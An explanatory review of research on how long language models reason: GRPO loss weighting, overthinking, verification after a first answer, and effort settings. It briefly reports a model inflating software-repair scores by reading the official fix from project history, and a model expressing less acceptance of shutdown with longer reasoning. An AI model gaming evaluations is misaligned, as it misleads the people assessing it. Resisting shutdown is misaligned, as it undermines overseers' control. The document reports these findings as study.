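Each step of the short success has 100 times the weight of a step in the other outcomes. The update makes the short success more likely, mostly by making the long success less likely, but some of the lost probability goes to failure, so the success rate falls on average. With these starting probabilities, this happens only if the long outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also tried 1,176 combinations of starting probabilities. The success rate fell in none of them when the long outcomes were 10 times as long, and in 156 when they were 100 times as long.

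This harm comes from differences in length among the right answers or among the wrong ones, as between C and D. Wrong answers being longer than right ones isn't enough to cause it. If all right answers had one length and all wrong answers another, dividing by length would change the size of the update but not its direction.

Dividing by length can also give worse results than an unbiased update at first and better results later. In Schwab's simulation of a task with several branching decisions, the average reward started at 0.855. After 512 attempts, it had risen by 0.021 with the unbiased update and fallen by 0.004 with the length-normalized one. After 8,192 attempts, it was 0.955 with the unbiased update and 0.971 with the length-normalized one, which also finished ahead at half and at twice the learning rate. The shortest path in this task always earned the full reward, which probably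 explains the recovery, since dividing by length favors short successes. The simulation did not involve a language model, so it shows only that a biased update can still produce the better policy.

No weighting is clearly best, and current training recipes differ. DeepSeek's formula from late 2025 and NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE, a 2026 method for training agents, both average over the tokens of each attempt. Schwab notes that FlashREINFORCE's developers treat dividing by the attempt's length as a practical approximation. The training library verl instead averages over all tokens by default, according to Huang and colleagues.

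*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO's fixed constant because dividing by length shortened its model's answers. The constant is usually used because dividing by length can lengthen failed attempts at mathematics problems. The model lists the objects in crowded images, and a good list of about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a poor one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Early in training, short lists were also more likely to score above average. Dividing by length gave their tokens more weight, which taught the model to list fewer objects.

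### What "unbiased" means

An update is unbiased only with respect to a particular goal. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows how this changes the goal. If $p$ is the chance of solving a question, Dr. GRPO's update raises the average of $p$, while dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO raise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ when groups are large. The second goal explains why GRPO gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest questions. Both goals are highest when the model solves every question, and you could reasonably prefer either. The division by length is harder to defend this way, because Schwab proves that, with the usual baseline, the resulting update generally isn't the gradient of any objective.

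An unbiased loss can still change the average length of responses. Suppose each step changes a response's probability in proportion to that probability times the response's advantage. The average length then changes in proportion to the sum of advantage times length. *Cliff* uses this sum, which does suit a loss that doesn't divide by each answer's length. The sum is negative in the example, so responses get shorter. If the right answers were the longer ones, responses would get longer under the same loss. That fits Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which responses still grew at first under Dr. GRPO.

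All of this describes the average gradient at the start of an update. After the first step, clipping removes some tokens from the loss. The optimizer also changes the update. Fontana and colleagues find that AdamW, the optimizer most developers use, makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the rewards. A constant factor such as Dr. GRPO's division by the length cap may therefore matter little, but the relative weights of tokens still matter.

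An unbiased loss also can't remove wasted length on questions the model always gets right. Habits learned on harder questions may have made those answers longer, but their advantages are all zero, so no way of weighting the tokens will shorten them.

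## Whether longer reasoning is more accurate

Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones. Fatemi and colleagues compared the two in four models on three sets of questions, and the wrong answers had the higher average every time. These are the average token counts on two of the sets:

| Model | MATH-500, right | MATH-500, wrong | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
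| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

DeepSeek trained the first two models to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The other two write much shorter chains of thought, so the pattern isn't limited to reasoning models.

Longer answers can be wrong more often without the length causing the mistakes, because hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. In the same data, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged about 4,900 tokens on MATH-500 and got 83% of its answers right. On AIME 2024, which has harder problems, it averaged about 12,200 tokens and got 30% right. MATH-500 also mixes easy and hard problems, so difficulty affects both length and accuracy within that benchmark too.

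Suppose the length of a model's reasoning has no effect on its accuracy on any question. The model gives 800 answers to easy questions, each 2,000 tokens long, and 95% are right. It also gives 200 answers to hard questions, each 12,000 tokens long, and 30% are right. Its right answers then average about 2,700 tokens and its wrong ones about 9,800. These averages would be the same even if the model had needed all 12,000 tokens to get any hard question right.

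The length cap widens the gap in average length between wrong and correct responses, because a response that hits the cap is both very long and wrong. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because a longer response has more chances to reach a dead end, such as endless repetition, from which the model is unlikely to recover. That is plausible, but we can't tell from average lengths whether the gap comes from dead ends or from harder problems.

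Comparing several attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant, but an attempt may run long because the model has already made a mistake. Comparing models trained to write at different lengths avoids both this problem and the effect of difficulty, as long as the training didn't change anything else that affects accuracy.

### Models trained to different lengths

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota made the most careful comparison of this kind in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They started from three small models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained many versions of each, changing how strongly the training discouraged length. Some versions had no length penalty and used either GRPO's or DAPO's way of averaging the loss. The rest used one of three methods that favor short answers. The team applied one of these, the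 Adaptive Length Penalty, to all three models. It sets the reward for a response $o$ to

$$r(o)=\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]-\beta\,|o|\,\max\left(p,\tfrac1G\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group's $G$ responses that are correct, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.0001$ and groups of 16, a 5,000-token response loses 0.5 points on a question the model always solves but about 0.03 on one it never solves.

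The team tested the models on four sets of mathematics problems, and also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems. That model was most accurate at a middle length on every problem set, and its versions with the longest answers did worse. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked less sharply for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly beat the best penalized one.

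AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics sets, was the exception. Both Qwen3 models kept improving on it as their answers got longer, Qwen3-1.7B from 27.4% to 35.6% and Qwen3-4B-Base from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that, on problems this hard, even the versions with the longest answers hadn't reached the length beyond which accuracy falls.

They also checked two simpler explanations, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first was that long answers scored badly because they hit the 32,000-token limit in testing. Doubling the limit left the pattern intact, and most answers that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. The second was that versions with short answers scored badly because they saw fewer tokens in training. Those versions still did worse when every version got the same 576 hours of processor time.

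The Adaptive Length Penalty penalizes length in wrong answers as well as right ones, so it may have improved accuracy by discouraging rambling failures during training, even if short answers are not better in themselves. Results also vary between training runs. One run with a length penalty failed outright, then succeeded when the team restarted it with the same settings. A gap of 5 percentage points on a 30-problem exam is about one and a half problems, so the repeated pattern across models and tests is more convincing than any one comparison.

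The results fit poorly with the view that responses grow only because longer ones earn more reward. Training rewards individual correct answers, yet Qwen3-4B-Base's responses grew to a length at which it solved fewer AIME 2024 problems than a version with shorter responses. GRPO's division by response length can't be the cause, because the version trained without a length penalty used DAPO's averaging, which doesn't include that division. The view that habits spread from hard problems to easy ones fits better, since the same extra length helped on AIME 2025 and hurt on AIME 2024. But neither exam was part of the training, so the extra length may have earned its reward on other questions.

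### Better majority answers, more scattered attempts

Nohara and colleagues also sampled each question many times and checked the majority answer. As responses got longer, the majority answer was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of single attempts leveled off or fell. Meanwhile, more of the attempts disagreed with the majority.

A small example shows how both can happen. A model attempts two questions ten times each, first with short reasoning and then with long reasoning:

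| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10 right | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
| Question 2 | 2 right, 8 with the same wrong answer | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers |
| Single attempts right | 60% | 55% |
| Majority answers right | 50% | 100% |
| Attempts outside the majority | 10% | 45% |

With long reasoning, the model's attempts at Question 2 no longer agree on a wrong answer, and the majority answer becomes correct. But long reasoning also causes occasional errors on Question 1, which the model already answered correctly, and single attempts become slightly less accurate overall.

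Very short reasoning can also make answers less consistent. In both the 1.5-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-1.7B, disagreement between attempts was lowest at a middle length. Attempts with too few tokens did not converge on any answer. At longer lengths, more attempts differed from the majority answer, even though that answer was correct more often than at shorter lengths.

This is good evidence for part of the first view, since it would be hard to explain why the most common answer improves if the extra text were only padding. But users usually ask once, and the training reward also scores single answers, so the growth still looks excessive by the standard used in training. Majority voting doesn't necessarily justify the extra length either, because the comparison gave every version the same number of attempts rather than the same number of tokens. Sixteen answers of 12,000 tokens use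 about as many tokens as 29 answers of 6,600.

### Forcing a model to continue

The most direct test keeps the model fixed and changes only how long it reasons. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. To lengthen the reasoning, they replaced the end marker with "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. To shorten it, they capped the number of tokens.

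As reasoning grew longer, accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on grade-school problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one series, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning length increased from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Some of the early rise probably came from the cap interrupting fewer solutions.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve with a model of scatter. Imagine that answers lie on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance $s^2$, centered a distance $d$ from the right answer, and the reward is another bell curve with variance $w^2$, centered on the right answer. The expected reward is

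$$\mathbb E[r]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(s^2+w^2)}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(s^2+w^2)}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward is highest when $s^2+w^2=d^2$. If the model's typical answer is far off, spreading its answers out means some may land near the right one, but spreading them beyond the optimum only moves answers away. If the typical answer is already right, any extra spread lowers the reward. Samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter model became more varied as the team added more "Wait"s.

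On this account, the early improvement is an illusion, because the model has only become more random. But the equation assumes that the center doesn't move. Nohara and colleagues found that in trained models the center moves toward the right answer as responses get longer, so randomness can't fully explain the improvement in those models.

The experiment also forces models to continue after they have finished a grade-school problem. Repeatedly inserting "Wait" puts a model in a situation it rarely encountered in training, and it may then abandon a correct answer. The late drop in accuracy shows that forced continuation is harmful, but it is weak evidence about reasoning that a model continues on its own.

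The practical result is better supported. Splitting 16,000 tokens among independent attempts and taking the majority answer gave up to 22% higher accuracy than using them all to extend a single attempt.

### Tasks where more reasoning hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model less accurate. They varied length in two ways. In one, they asked models to use more or less reasoning. In the other, they let models reason freely, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

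The simplest task was a counting question in which the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on the probability version, though o3 also wrote less.

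o3 had trouble with a different version, in which a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. One prompt described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because they hid the resemblance to the well-known problem.

The team also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this. The extra reasoning seems to have hurt mainly when the model had no data to test its ideas against.

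Some of the tests were logic puzzles, which involve working out from a list of clues who lives where and does what. When Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned freely, each model's longest answers to a puzzle were less accurate than its shortest. When asked to reason more, DeepSeek-R1 got worse, while Claude Opus 4 improved, then declined, then recovered. o3 showed no clear trend except on the largest puzzles, where it improved.

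Gema and colleagues take this to mean that models are more prone to overthinking when they set their own length. Another explanation is that models reason for longer when an attempt is already going wrong. The longest answers contained more guessing and second-guessing, which fits either explanation. But if length itself lowered accuracy, asking for longer reasoning should have lowered it more consistently.

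*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applied the same five-answer method to four other benchmarks. With misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four. Without it, longer answers were less accurate on two and more accurate on the other two, so the relationship between length and accuracy seems to depend heavily on distraction. The method has the same limitation here, because distraction could itself make an answer both longer and less accurate.

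Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, not to represent ordinary use. They found that models stayed accurate with extended reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. Longer reasoning can also change answers that are neither right nor wrong. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it felt about being shut down, the share of answers that expressed acceptance fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning increased. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

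### Effort settings on recent models

Many reasoning models now have a setting for how much effort to spend, so researchers can vary length without inserting words into the text. Higher settings usually raise scores. *Exstill* (2026) collects some developers' figures. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many tokens. GLM-5.3's score on a programming benchmark rose from 31.4% to 34.5% as its output grew from about 50,000 to 75,000 tokens per task.

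Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. Models often solved more tasks in total with more effort, but they could also fail tasks they had solved with less. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on the 89 command-line tasks, it solved five that it had previously failed but failed eight that it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

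Losses like these can happen by chance, so they don't show that more effort did harm. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues ran each command-line and repair task only once per setting. When they ran another benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

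Gains in accuracy can also be misleading. In the software repairs, some of what looked like better reasoning was a more thorough search for the official fix, which the project's history sometimes contained. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the team removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

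*TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles and found that those using more reasoning tokens succeeded less often (correlation −0.75). This may be because weaker models write more, not because writing more lowers accuracy. When the researchers varied the reasoning effort of four models, more effort helped some of them. The stronger models used a larger share of their reasoning on hard puzzles, while the weaker ones wrote almost as much on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

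Turning reasoning on can matter more than extending it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on short factual questions rose from 20.1% to 41.4% with an average of just 477 reasoning tokens. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model deciding whether to accept an option now or keep going chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning and in 74 without it.

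Reasoning was much less helpful for picking stocks. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rank 100 US stocks on each of 241 days in 2024. They simulated buying the top ten, betting against the bottom ten and holding each position for five days. They gave the models numerical data, news, or news without company names, and compared low reasoning effort with little or none.

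None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. Six estimates were positive and three negative, all with wide margins of error. The largest estimate was a gain of 6.2 basis points (0.062%) a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to +19.6. The comparisons could easily have missed a substantial gain or loss.

Chen and Wang found one case where reasoning hurt. When they repeated the test three times on 48 of the dates, low reasoning effort cost DeepSeek-Flash 9.0 basis points a day (interval −16.2 to −1.8) on news without company names. But over the full year, the same comparison gave a small and uncertain gain of 1.4 basis points, so the harm may be specific to those dates. Results didn't steadily improve or worsen with more effort. With named companies, DeepSeek-Flash did better at maximum effort than at high effort, but no better than with no reasoning.

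Extra tokens allow more computation, but they can't supply missing information. Most of the portfolios lost money at both settings, which suggests that the inputs contained little that could predict returns. In the decisions about when to stop, by contrast, the model had enough information to work out the best action.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, makes the best-known argument that longer reasoning has limits. It uses four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with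 another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of different sizes. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning were about as accurate as the reasoning models or more accurate, and they used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero.

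The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models began to fail completely. The models then wrote less, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. In mathematics, by contrast, failed answers are the longer ones. Giving the models a correct procedure didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

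Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the tests were faulty. At about ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit allowed. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. River Crossing also has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so models got zero on unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

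Apple removed the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and the main result still held. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the solution easily fits within the token limit. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen replies that models cut their answers short well before they have to. That may explain some of the failures and the drop in tokens, but it doesn't explain wrong moves early in the list.

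Small errors can explain more of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Its accuracy drops sharply even though it is no worse at making each move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks relabeled at random so that a memorized answer wouldn't work. As the list of moves got longer, accuracy collapsed in the pattern that accumulating errors would produce.

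Shojaee and colleagues argue that random sampling isn't the main cause of the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed when it always chose its most probable token. But a model can make mistakes without random sampling, so this doesn't rule out accumulating errors. River Crossing is harder to explain by accumulating errors, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. The researchers suggest that such puzzles may be rare in the training data.

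Newer models also lose accuracy sharply once puzzles pass a certain size. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often dropped by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They take a sudden drop as a sign that models match patterns rather than reason. But they also note that a fixed chance of error at each step makes success collapse as solutions get longer, so a sudden drop doesn't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

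In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested whether models fail at long calculations even when earlier mistakes can't carry over. They gave models some data and the first part of a hidden logical formula, and asked only for the next term. Supplying the earlier terms kept mistakes from building up, but using those terms took more calculation as the formula grew. Both small and frontier models failed once the formula was long enough. This collapse disappeared when the models could write and run code.

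Shojaee and colleagues ruled out such tools because they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. For someone who only needs the puzzle solved, a short program is better than a long chain of thought. The program for 15 disks takes fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000.

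## What models do after they first reach an answer

Reasoning models often state an answer long before their response ends. The text after that point is the easiest part of a chain of thought to evaluate, because researchers can compare the first answer with the last and count the tokens in between. This requires the full reasoning text, which OpenAI hides. Some experiments also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer early. The evidence therefore comes from open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

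### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "overthinking" in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached 5 within the first 39 tokens of a 901-token response, then solved the problem twelve more times, using methods that included subtraction, binary numbers and Roman numerals.

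Chen and colleagues call each part of a response that states an answer a solution, and they had another language model mark where each one begins and ends. Their first measure, outcome efficiency, is the share of tokens that the model needed to reach its first right answer:

$$\xi_O=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\,\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\hat T_i$ is the number of tokens up to its first correct answer. The factor $\sigma_i$ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, the outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

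Process efficiency is the share of tokens in solutions that try a new method, whether or not they are right:

$$\xi_P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{D_i}{T_i}$$

$D_i$ is the total number of tokens in the first solution that uses each method. The thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 use seven methods, and $D_i$ is 323, so the process efficiency is 35.8%.

On MATH-500, QwQ averaged 3.2 solutions per response, with an outcome efficiency of 52.3% and a process efficiency of 71.2%. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 solutions, with efficiencies of 51.0% and 66.2%. When a response contained a right answer, the first solution was right more than 92% of the time. Both models wrote more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, which fits the idea that models carry the habit of checking from hard problems to easy ones.

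These scores may overstate how wasteful the models are, because outcome efficiency counts all checking as waste. A model that always solves the problem correctly and then does one check of the same length scores 50%. The score also depends on accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote only one solution per problem but scored 75.4%, which is its accuracy.

### Most checks confirm the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how each check affected the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight models, ranging in size from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion (DeepSeek-R1-0528). Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each chain of thought line by line and recorded every line that gave an answer or left only a trivial last step. People reviewed 426 of these records and judged 94% correct.

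The team calls the text between two consecutive answers a reflection and sorts reflections into five types:

| Answer before | Answer after | Type |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | confirmatory |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | confirmatory |
| wrong | right | corrective |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | no special name |
| right | wrong | no special name |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. But a response can contain several reflections, and a single correction can make its final answer right. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per response, or about six reflections after the first answer. Its first answers were right 92.2% of the time and its final answers 97.4%, so reflection removed two-thirds of the errors.

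### When checking pays

Checking raises accuracy if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that checking corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,s$$

This is positive only if $c/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. When 90% of first answers are right, a wrong answer must be more than nine times as likely to change to a right one as a right answer is to change to a wrong one.

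The gain then has to be weighed against the tokens. The numbers in this table are invented, with 1,000 questions in each column:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 990 | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 4 of 10 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 500 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 of 990 | 9 of 900 | 5 of 500 |
| Net change in right answers | −6 | +11 | +45 |
| Tokens of checking per question | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
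| Tokens per extra right answer | no gain | 182,000 | 89,000 |

Checking changes about 1% of right answers to wrong ones in every column. On easy questions, it corrects 40% of the errors, but there are so few errors that accuracy still falls. On hard questions, it corrects only 10% of the errors but produces the largest gain for the compute it uses.

Kang and colleagues report accuracy and token counts that allow the same calculation for Qwen3-8B. OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad-level problems.

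| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens after first answer | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,345 | 45,000 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 3,326 | 44,000 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 3,472 | 289,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 3,705 | 128,000 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 3,676 | 919,000 |

Checking helped on every benchmark, but the extra length per additional correct answer varied about twentyfold. The largest figures are very uncertain because the gain on AIME 2024 amounts to about four responses out of 960. The gains on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench may be too high. Some of their answers are expressions, whereas AIME answers are all whole numbers, so gpt-oss-120b may more often have recorded an incomplete first answer on these two benchmarks, which then counted as wrong.

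The team also tried stopping Qwen3-8B early. One small model detected answers in the chain of thought, and another was used to choose, based on the question, whether to stop at the first answer or the third. Across the five benchmarks, this saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5 points. Always stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, so removing the later reasoning reduces accuracy even though that reasoning mostly confirms earlier answers.

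### What models learn from checks

Kang and colleagues also ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which reflective training examples improved a model's first answers. They took correct responses that stated the right answer more than six times and cut each one after the first statement of the answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that wrote the original response then finished each shortened version. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the set with six answers per example covered about half as many questions as the set with one.

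Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 4.05 points higher on average after training on the six-answer examples. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. The models also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, so they had learned to reflect more as well as to give better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks expose the model being trained to several ways of solving the same problem.

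Training on examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct their mistakes. As the share of training examples in which a reflection fixed a mistake rose from 0% to 100%, each model's accuracy stayed within 1.7 points, and the chance that a model followed a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

Reinforcement learning seems to work in a similar way. Kang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Better first answers added 7.7 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger one, while reflection after the first answer added only 0.1 and 0.3. This is evidence against the idea that responses grow because a model earns more reward by checking finished answers. Longer reasoning could still be how the model gets better, since it may also check its steps on the way to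 a first answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote 10,723 tokens before its first answer and 3,676 after it, so most of the length on hard problems comes before the first answer.

### How much of the text a model needs

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured redundancy without waiting for the model to state an answer. They divided each correct chain of thought into $N$ steps, cut it after step $k$, and made the model answer immediately. If $k^\star$ is the earliest cut that gives the right answer, redundancy is

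$$\rho=1-\frac{k^\star}{N}$$

A chain of 50 steps that already gives the right answer after step 10 has a redundancy of 80%.

The team applied this to 1,880 correct responses from four models on grade-school problems and MATH-500. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. It was much lower when GPT-4o mini, which doesn't write a long chain of thought, had to answer from the same partial text. These are the MATH-500 averages:

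| Model that wrote the text | Redundancy, same model answers | Redundancy, GPT-4o mini answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Redundancy fell as problems got harder, from 73.1% on the easiest MATH problems to 46.1% on the hardest for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from 94.7% to 84.7% for QwQ-32B.

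The figure can be high even when the answer isn't yet in the text. In one seating problem, the first of 141 steps only set up the count, yet it was enough to get the right answer. The rest of the calculation must have happened inside the network.

Measuring redundancy from the first correct answer also counts lucky guesses. If a forced answer had an independent 20% chance of being right after each of 50 steps, the first correct one would come after about five steps on average. Redundancy would then be about 90%, even though the model was never reliable. Real answers forced at neighboring steps are much more alike than independent guesses, so the effect should be smaller, but it always raises redundancy.

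### Right answers that turn wrong

Zhai and colleagues include only responses that end correctly, so they can't detect harm. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, also force an answer after every line, but they include responses that end wrong. They call the extra reasoning verbose if the final answer is still right, and harmful if the model could have given the right answer earlier but ends with a wrong one. Most of their tests use questions about images. These are the results for two models on text alone, where GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

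| Model and benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some point | Right earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Qwen3 would get 91.7% of the AIME attempts right if it always stopped at its first correct answer, but using that rule requires the answer key.

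These rates are hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding of modest net gains from reflection, probably mainly because the two papers count answers differently. Kang and colleagues count answers that the model wrote without interruption, while Caldarella and colleagues also count guesses that they forced by interrupting it. Some of those guesses could be right by chance, since five independent guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time, and Qwen3's responses to GPQA averaged 125 lines.

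Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation because, on the image questions, the harmful rate was higher with free-form answers (24%) than with multiple choice (11%). This is reasonable, since lucky guesses are rarer without a list of options. But the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty and response length.

Some of the reversals are clearly real. One model correctly worked out that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its explanation. Another model classified 4,842 harmful responses to image questions and attributed most of them to faulty logic or misread images. Arithmetic errors were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark.

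Stopping the model once its answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines lowered accuracy, from 66.5% without the rule to 64.3% with a five-line rule and 63.2% with a two-line rule. The paper also reports that the five-line rule raised the harmful rate from 10.1% to 18.4%, but this is inconsistent with the accuracy figures. Accuracy plus the harmful rate equals the share of responses that were right at some point. Stopping early can't increase that share, yet the reported figures have it rising from 76.6% to 82.7%.

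### The case for checking

A check can be worth making even if it finds no mistake, because the first answer could have been wrong. If one first answer in ten is wrong and a check would catch the mistake, nine checks in ten will look wasted afterward, but skipping them all would mean missing the mistake. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer, not whether the step was wasted.

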